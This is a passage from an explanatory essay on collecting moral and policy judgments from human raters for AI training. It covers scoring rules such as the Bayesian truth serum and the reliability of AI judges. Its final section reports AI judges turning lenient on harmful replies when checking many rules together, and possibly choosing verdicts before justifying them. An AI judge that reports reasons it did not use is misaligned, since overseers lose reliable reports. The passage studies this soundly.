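| Which reply best fits company policy? | The written standard's verdict | Items that the policy clearly decides |
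| Which reply do you expect the client to mark as correct? | The expected answer | Items for which the client has an answer |

The second question is close to one of Coyne's sample wordings. A wrong answer to the third is a factual mistake about the client, so the client can pay for accuracy on that question without penalizing anyone's opinion.

If a rater's own judgment differs from the policy's verdict, the rater disagrees with the policy. If the policy's verdict differs from the expected answer, the rater thinks checkers don't follow the policy. If the rater's own judgment differs from the expected answer, the rater has a reason to switch to the expected answer on that item.

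To find out whether raters switch from their own answer to the one they think the client prefers, the client also needs the labels the same raters enter in ordinary work, where they give only one answer. Suppose 60 of 100 raters say they prefer reply A, 90 expect the client to prefer it, and 88 entered A in ordinary work. Those labels are closer to what the raters expect the client to prefer than to what they prefer themselves. If only 62 had entered A, it would suggest that most raters entered their own preference even when they expected the client to disagree. The client should compare answers rater by rater, because ten people who switch to A and ten who switch to B leave the totals unchanged.

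The design fails if raters don't believe that the first question is unscored. A rater who is afraid of being marked wrong will enter the expected answer there too, and the matching answers will look like sincere agreement. It would help if an outside team collected the first answer anonymously, but the client would then need a code to link each rater's answers.

Predicting other people's answers might also change a rater's own. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen had one group of UK participants answer seven questions, predicting everyone's answers to each question as they went. Another group answered all seven before predicting anything. The groups' answers differed significantly on one question, about the nature of truth, but the comparison wasn't planned in advance, and a stricter test found no significant difference. The effect is probably small,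 and a client can avoid it by collecting all the personal judgments first.

Three questions also take longer than one, and a bored rater may copy the first answer into the other two boxes. A client could save time by giving each question to a different random group. The client could still compare the groups' totals, but couldn't tell which raters would have answered the three questions differently.

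### Effort checks that work for dissenters

A comprehension question can have a correct answer even if the moral question doesn't. For example, the answer to "Which reply advises telling the mother now?" is A, even for a rater who prefers B. A client can reject work for wrong answers to such questions without favouring either opinion. The check shows only that the text was read. It wouldn't catch contractors who use AI to do the rating, because a language model would pass easily.

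Generic attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, partly measure experience with attention checks. Schoenegger and Verheyen cite a study by Hauser and Schwarz in which 95% of Mechanical Turk workers passed one, compared with 39% of students. On an unfamiliar check, only 25.5% of the workers and 2.2% of the students passed. It is unlikely that nearly all the students were careless, so a client who rejected everyone who failed would probably lose many honest people.

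A client can check raters' care by repeating items and comparing each rater's answers with their own earlier ones. Suppose the client shows ten items again a few days later, with the two replies in swapped positions, and requires at least eight matching choices. A careful rater who repeats a choice 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, whatever their opinions. Only 38% of honest dissenters passed the test with contested gold items in the earlier example. Someone who clicks at random passes about 5% of the time, and someone who always clicks the left-hand reply never passes.

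This check can't detect a rater who consistently predicts the client's answer, and it can make raters who are torn look careless. A rater who chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will match their earlier choice only 52% of the time, barely more often than someone clicking at random. An "unsure" option helps if the client doesn't count it as a mismatch or otherwise penalize it.

Raters can misuse that option too. Someone in a hurry may click "unsure" on everything, which comprehension questions would partly deter. Raters who disagree with the majority may also choose it to avoid a penalty without lying. If 60 raters prefer A, 40 prefer B and half of those 40 choose "unsure", the client receives 60 labels for A, 20 for B and 20 unsure. If the client drops the unsure labels, support for A appears to be 75% instead of 60%. The client should report the share of unsure labels and find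 out why raters chose them, perhaps by letting raters choose between "I am torn" and "I would rather not say".

Gold items are still useful where the written standard determines the answer. If the policy is to leave family decisions to the user, a reply that says "you must never tell her" breaks it, whatever the rater thinks about telling her. Before using such an item, the client could show it to people who know the policy but disagree about whether to tell her. If their verdicts differ, either the verdicts reflect their opinions or the policy has a gap, and the client shouldn't score anyone on the item.

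### Recording which guideline a rater applied

Two raters can enter the same prescriptive label for different reasons. The guideline-centred method in *Let Guidelines Guide You* records these reasons. Raters see the guidelines but not the labels, and mark every guideline that fits the text. The researchers then convert the marked guidelines into labels with a fixed table.

For the cancer item, the guidelines might include "the reply pushes the user towards one option" and "the reply recommends keeping information from someone". A rater could mark only the first for reply A and both for reply B. Under a policy against steering users, the client's table would count the behavior in the first guideline as a violation. If the client later decided to prohibit only advice to keep information from someone, it could change the table and relabel the old items without hiring anyone.

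The researchers tried the method with four people, who used 12 guidelines to judge whether 200 sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. One pair chose labels in the ordinary way, and the other pair marked guidelines. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

| | Ordinary labels | Guideline-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on labels, first 100 sentences | 0.54 | 0.46 |
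| Agreement on labels, second 100 sentences | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Agreement on guidelines, first and second 100 | Not recorded | 0.29 and 0.39 |
| Time per 100 sentences | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

The guideline-centred pair marked different guidelines for 115 sentences, but for 66 of these their choices led to the same label. With ordinary labels, the researchers would have counted all 66 as agreement. The other pair said they relied increasingly on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. With only two people per method, the differences in agreement may reflect the people rather than the method, but the extra time is large enough to matter to any client.

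The researchers advise against asking for a label and a guideline together, although it would be quicker, because a rater could choose the label first and then look for a guideline to justify it. Hiding the labels makes that harder, but the researchers' claim that it guarantees raters will follow the guidelines is too strong. A rater who reads "pushes the user towards one option" can easily guess that the client disapproves, and may decide whether to mark it based on that guess.

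The derived labels may also be stricter than ordinary verdicts. In experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues, raters reported more violations when they marked features without seeing the rule, and guideline-centred raters do similar work. The method doesn't suit descriptive tasks, which have no detailed guidelines to mark.

### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

If nobody can verify an opinion, a client might still be able to pay people for stating it honestly. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a scoring rule for this purpose. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of the raters will give each possible answer. The rater's score is

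ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here k is the answer the rater gave, x̄ₖ is the share of raters who gave it, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that raters predicted for it (the nth root of the product of n predictions). The first part of the formula rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. The second part, summed over all possible answers j, scores the rater's own predictions yⱼ. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and the client chooses its weight, α.

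Suppose all raters know that either 60% or 80% of them prefer reply A, and consider the two figures equally likely. Each rater's own preference is a small piece of evidence about which figure is right. By Bayes' rule, a rater who prefers A should predict that 71% will choose A, and a rater who prefers B should predict 67%.

If the true figure is 60%, then 40% of honest raters choose B, but the average prediction for B was only 30%. B is surprisingly common and scores ln(0.40/0.30), or about 0.27 before rounding the 30%. A scores −0.15. The raters don't know the true figure when they answer, so they have to weigh both possibilities:

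| Answer | Score if 60% prefer A | Score if 80% prefer A | Expected by a rater who prefers A | Expected by a rater who prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.15 | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.27 | −0.39 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

Under Prelec's rule, both kinds of rater expect to do best by being honest. A rater who prefers B expects to be in the minority. Under output agreement they would switch to A, because a random colleague has a 67% chance of choosing it. Under Prelec's rule they stay with B, because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, and so expect the average prediction for it to be too low.

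This result requires many raters who start with the same beliefs about how opinion divides. Raters who share a preference must draw the same conclusion from that preference, and all raters must care about their average score and expect everyone else to be honest.

Moral dissenters may well break these assumptions. Members of a small religious community, for example, may know that only 5% of raters share their view when the average prediction is 10%. Their honest answer scores ln(0.05/0.10), or −0.69, while the majority's answer scores about 0.05, so they score higher by hiding their view. Honesty also brings no advantage if everyone already knows that exactly 60% prefer A, because predictions then match the results and both answers score ln(1), or zero.

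*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) describes a simpler variant that doesn't ask for predictions. The client publishes the shares of earlier answers and pays raters for matching a colleague's answer, with a larger payment for a rarer answer. If 60% of earlier raters chose A and 40% chose B, a match on A might pay $1/0.6, or $1.67, and a match on B $1/0.4, or $2.50. Choosing B then has the higher expected payment for a rater who thinks the colleague has more than a 40% chance of choosing it. The model assumes that each rater takes part only once and doesn't collude, which poorly describes people who work on a project for weeks and share guides.

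### Tests of the truth serum

An earlier study by Schoenegger found that the truth serum changed answers to four of seven questions, on topics such as torture, moral responsibility and free choice. Schoenegger and Verheyen then put the same questions to 706 people in four groups. Theirs was a registered replication, meaning that outside reviewers approved the plan before data collection began.

Participants in the truth serum group read that an algorithm would score how truthful and informative their answers were, and that the top third would earn an extra £1. The control group received only the basic £1.15. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly on any of the seven questions, although one result narrowly missed the strict threshold. The study was too small to rule out weaker effects than it was designed to detect. Participants also had no obvious reason to lie, since nobody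 would reject their work for an unpopular view of torture. The result therefore doesn't show whether the serum would help raters who fear a penalty.

The participants never saw the formula. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 payment rules for answers that nobody can verify, and notes that most tests of the serum also withhold the formula. Researchers instead tell people that honesty pays and ask them to trust the claim, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". One of his examples is the 2011 Mechanical Turk experiment in which the serum improved accuracy.

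People often answer more honestly when they are simply told that honest answers will earn them more. Lehmann describes an experiment in which people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, while a group facing a hypothetical choice said they would give 77%. A third group, told that honest answers would earn more, said 47%. This is encouraging, because wanting to seem generous is a little like wanting to please a client. But the claim is true only if the other participants are honest and the theory's assumptions are correct, so it can be deceptive. A rater who sees scores every week might discover that honest answers don't always earn more, and trust the client less.

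Payment rules of this kind can also make workers less truthful. In another experiment that Lehmann reviews, Mechanical Turk workers repeatedly played a simple game that paid them according to one another's reports. They quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while workers on fixed pay were more truthful. The game favoured fixed pay because honest reporting took no effort and collusion was easy.

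Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these rules yet, and that a new rule should have to do better than simply asking people. For a client who wants moral opinions, a flat fee and a credible promise not to score those opinions seem a better starting point than a payment formula raters can't understand.

### Different rules for different parts of a task

One chatbot reply can raise questions of style, fact and morality. Coyne recommends splitting the rating into parts, each with its own raters, wording, checks and way of combining labels. For the cancer item, a few trained raters could apply the company's style guide, and clinicians could check any medical claims. A representative sample of people could say whether the advice would offend them, without having their answers checked against gold items. The company would have to decide separately whether to let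 the public settle how far a chatbot may steer a family.

Nobody would then need to combine a fact, a policy and an opinion in one preference. But this could be expensive. A client that used one rater for style, three for facts and 20 for offence would pay for 24 labels instead of one. Coyne acknowledges that separate pipelines also need more computing power, and that beyond some number they would no longer be worthwhile.

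The client still has to combine the results. Suppose reply A beats reply B by 0.4 points on candour and loses by 0.6 on kindness. With equal weights B wins, but if candour counts double, A wins by 0.8 to 0.6, so the choice of weights decides the moral question. Coyne correctly replies that any single score already contains hidden weights. He adds that clients can use his three models to decide who should set them. That makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to choose who sets the weights.

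### AI judges and the written standard

A client could have an AI judge apply the written standard and ask people only for their own judgments. An AI judge costs far less per label and has no income to lose. But it can't replace raters in a survey of opinion, and it doesn't apply a standard neutrally because, as Coyne points out, a language model interprets written principles using whatever it absorbed from its training text.

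Different models can read the same rule differently. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* tested how AI judges applied an adapted version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of 56 rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. Before giving rules to human raters, a client could use such disagreement to find the ones that need rewriting.

A judge's verdict can also depend on how many rules it is given at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six AI judges 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each judge considered every rule alone and then all 57 together. Verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and the changes were almost always towards leniency.

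In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as a violation when it checked only the rule against regulated advice, but not when it checked all 57 rules together. In another case from Liao and colleagues, a chatbot told a user who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. The judge GPT-OSS-120B classified this as encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked only the relevant rule, but as safe when it checked all the rules.

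The researchers also measured how often a judge's verdict on the full set of rules contradicted its verdicts on the individual rules. With "yes, violated" scored as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, the verdict on the full set should equal the highest verdict on any single rule. The share of conversations that failed this test rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with 57.

Part of that rise could come from the number of checks alone. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of its separate checks, and these errors are independent, 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm in 68% of harmless conversations. This can't explain why verdicts on individual rules became more lenient, and the study has no answer key to show which verdicts are right. A judge that sees only "be creative" may be too strict with a plain factual reply, and seeing the other rules could correct that.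 But verdicts also became more lenient on a rule about preventing imminent harm, where leniency is more worrying.

Telling the judges to go through the rules one by one made three of them more consistent and two less so. Liao and colleagues then trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to match its full verdicts to its separate ones, which cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. They could equally have trained it to match its separate verdicts to its full ones, so a client has to decide which reading it wants. Rewriting the rules to state which ones take priority and when exceptions apply also helped. Two revised versions made the judge consistent on 18% and 21% of the conversations where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on only 4% of those where it had been consistent.

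*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that even a consistent judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. The client could ask an AI judge which guideline it applied and check the answer, but the judge, like a human rater, could choose the verdict first and the guideline afterwards.
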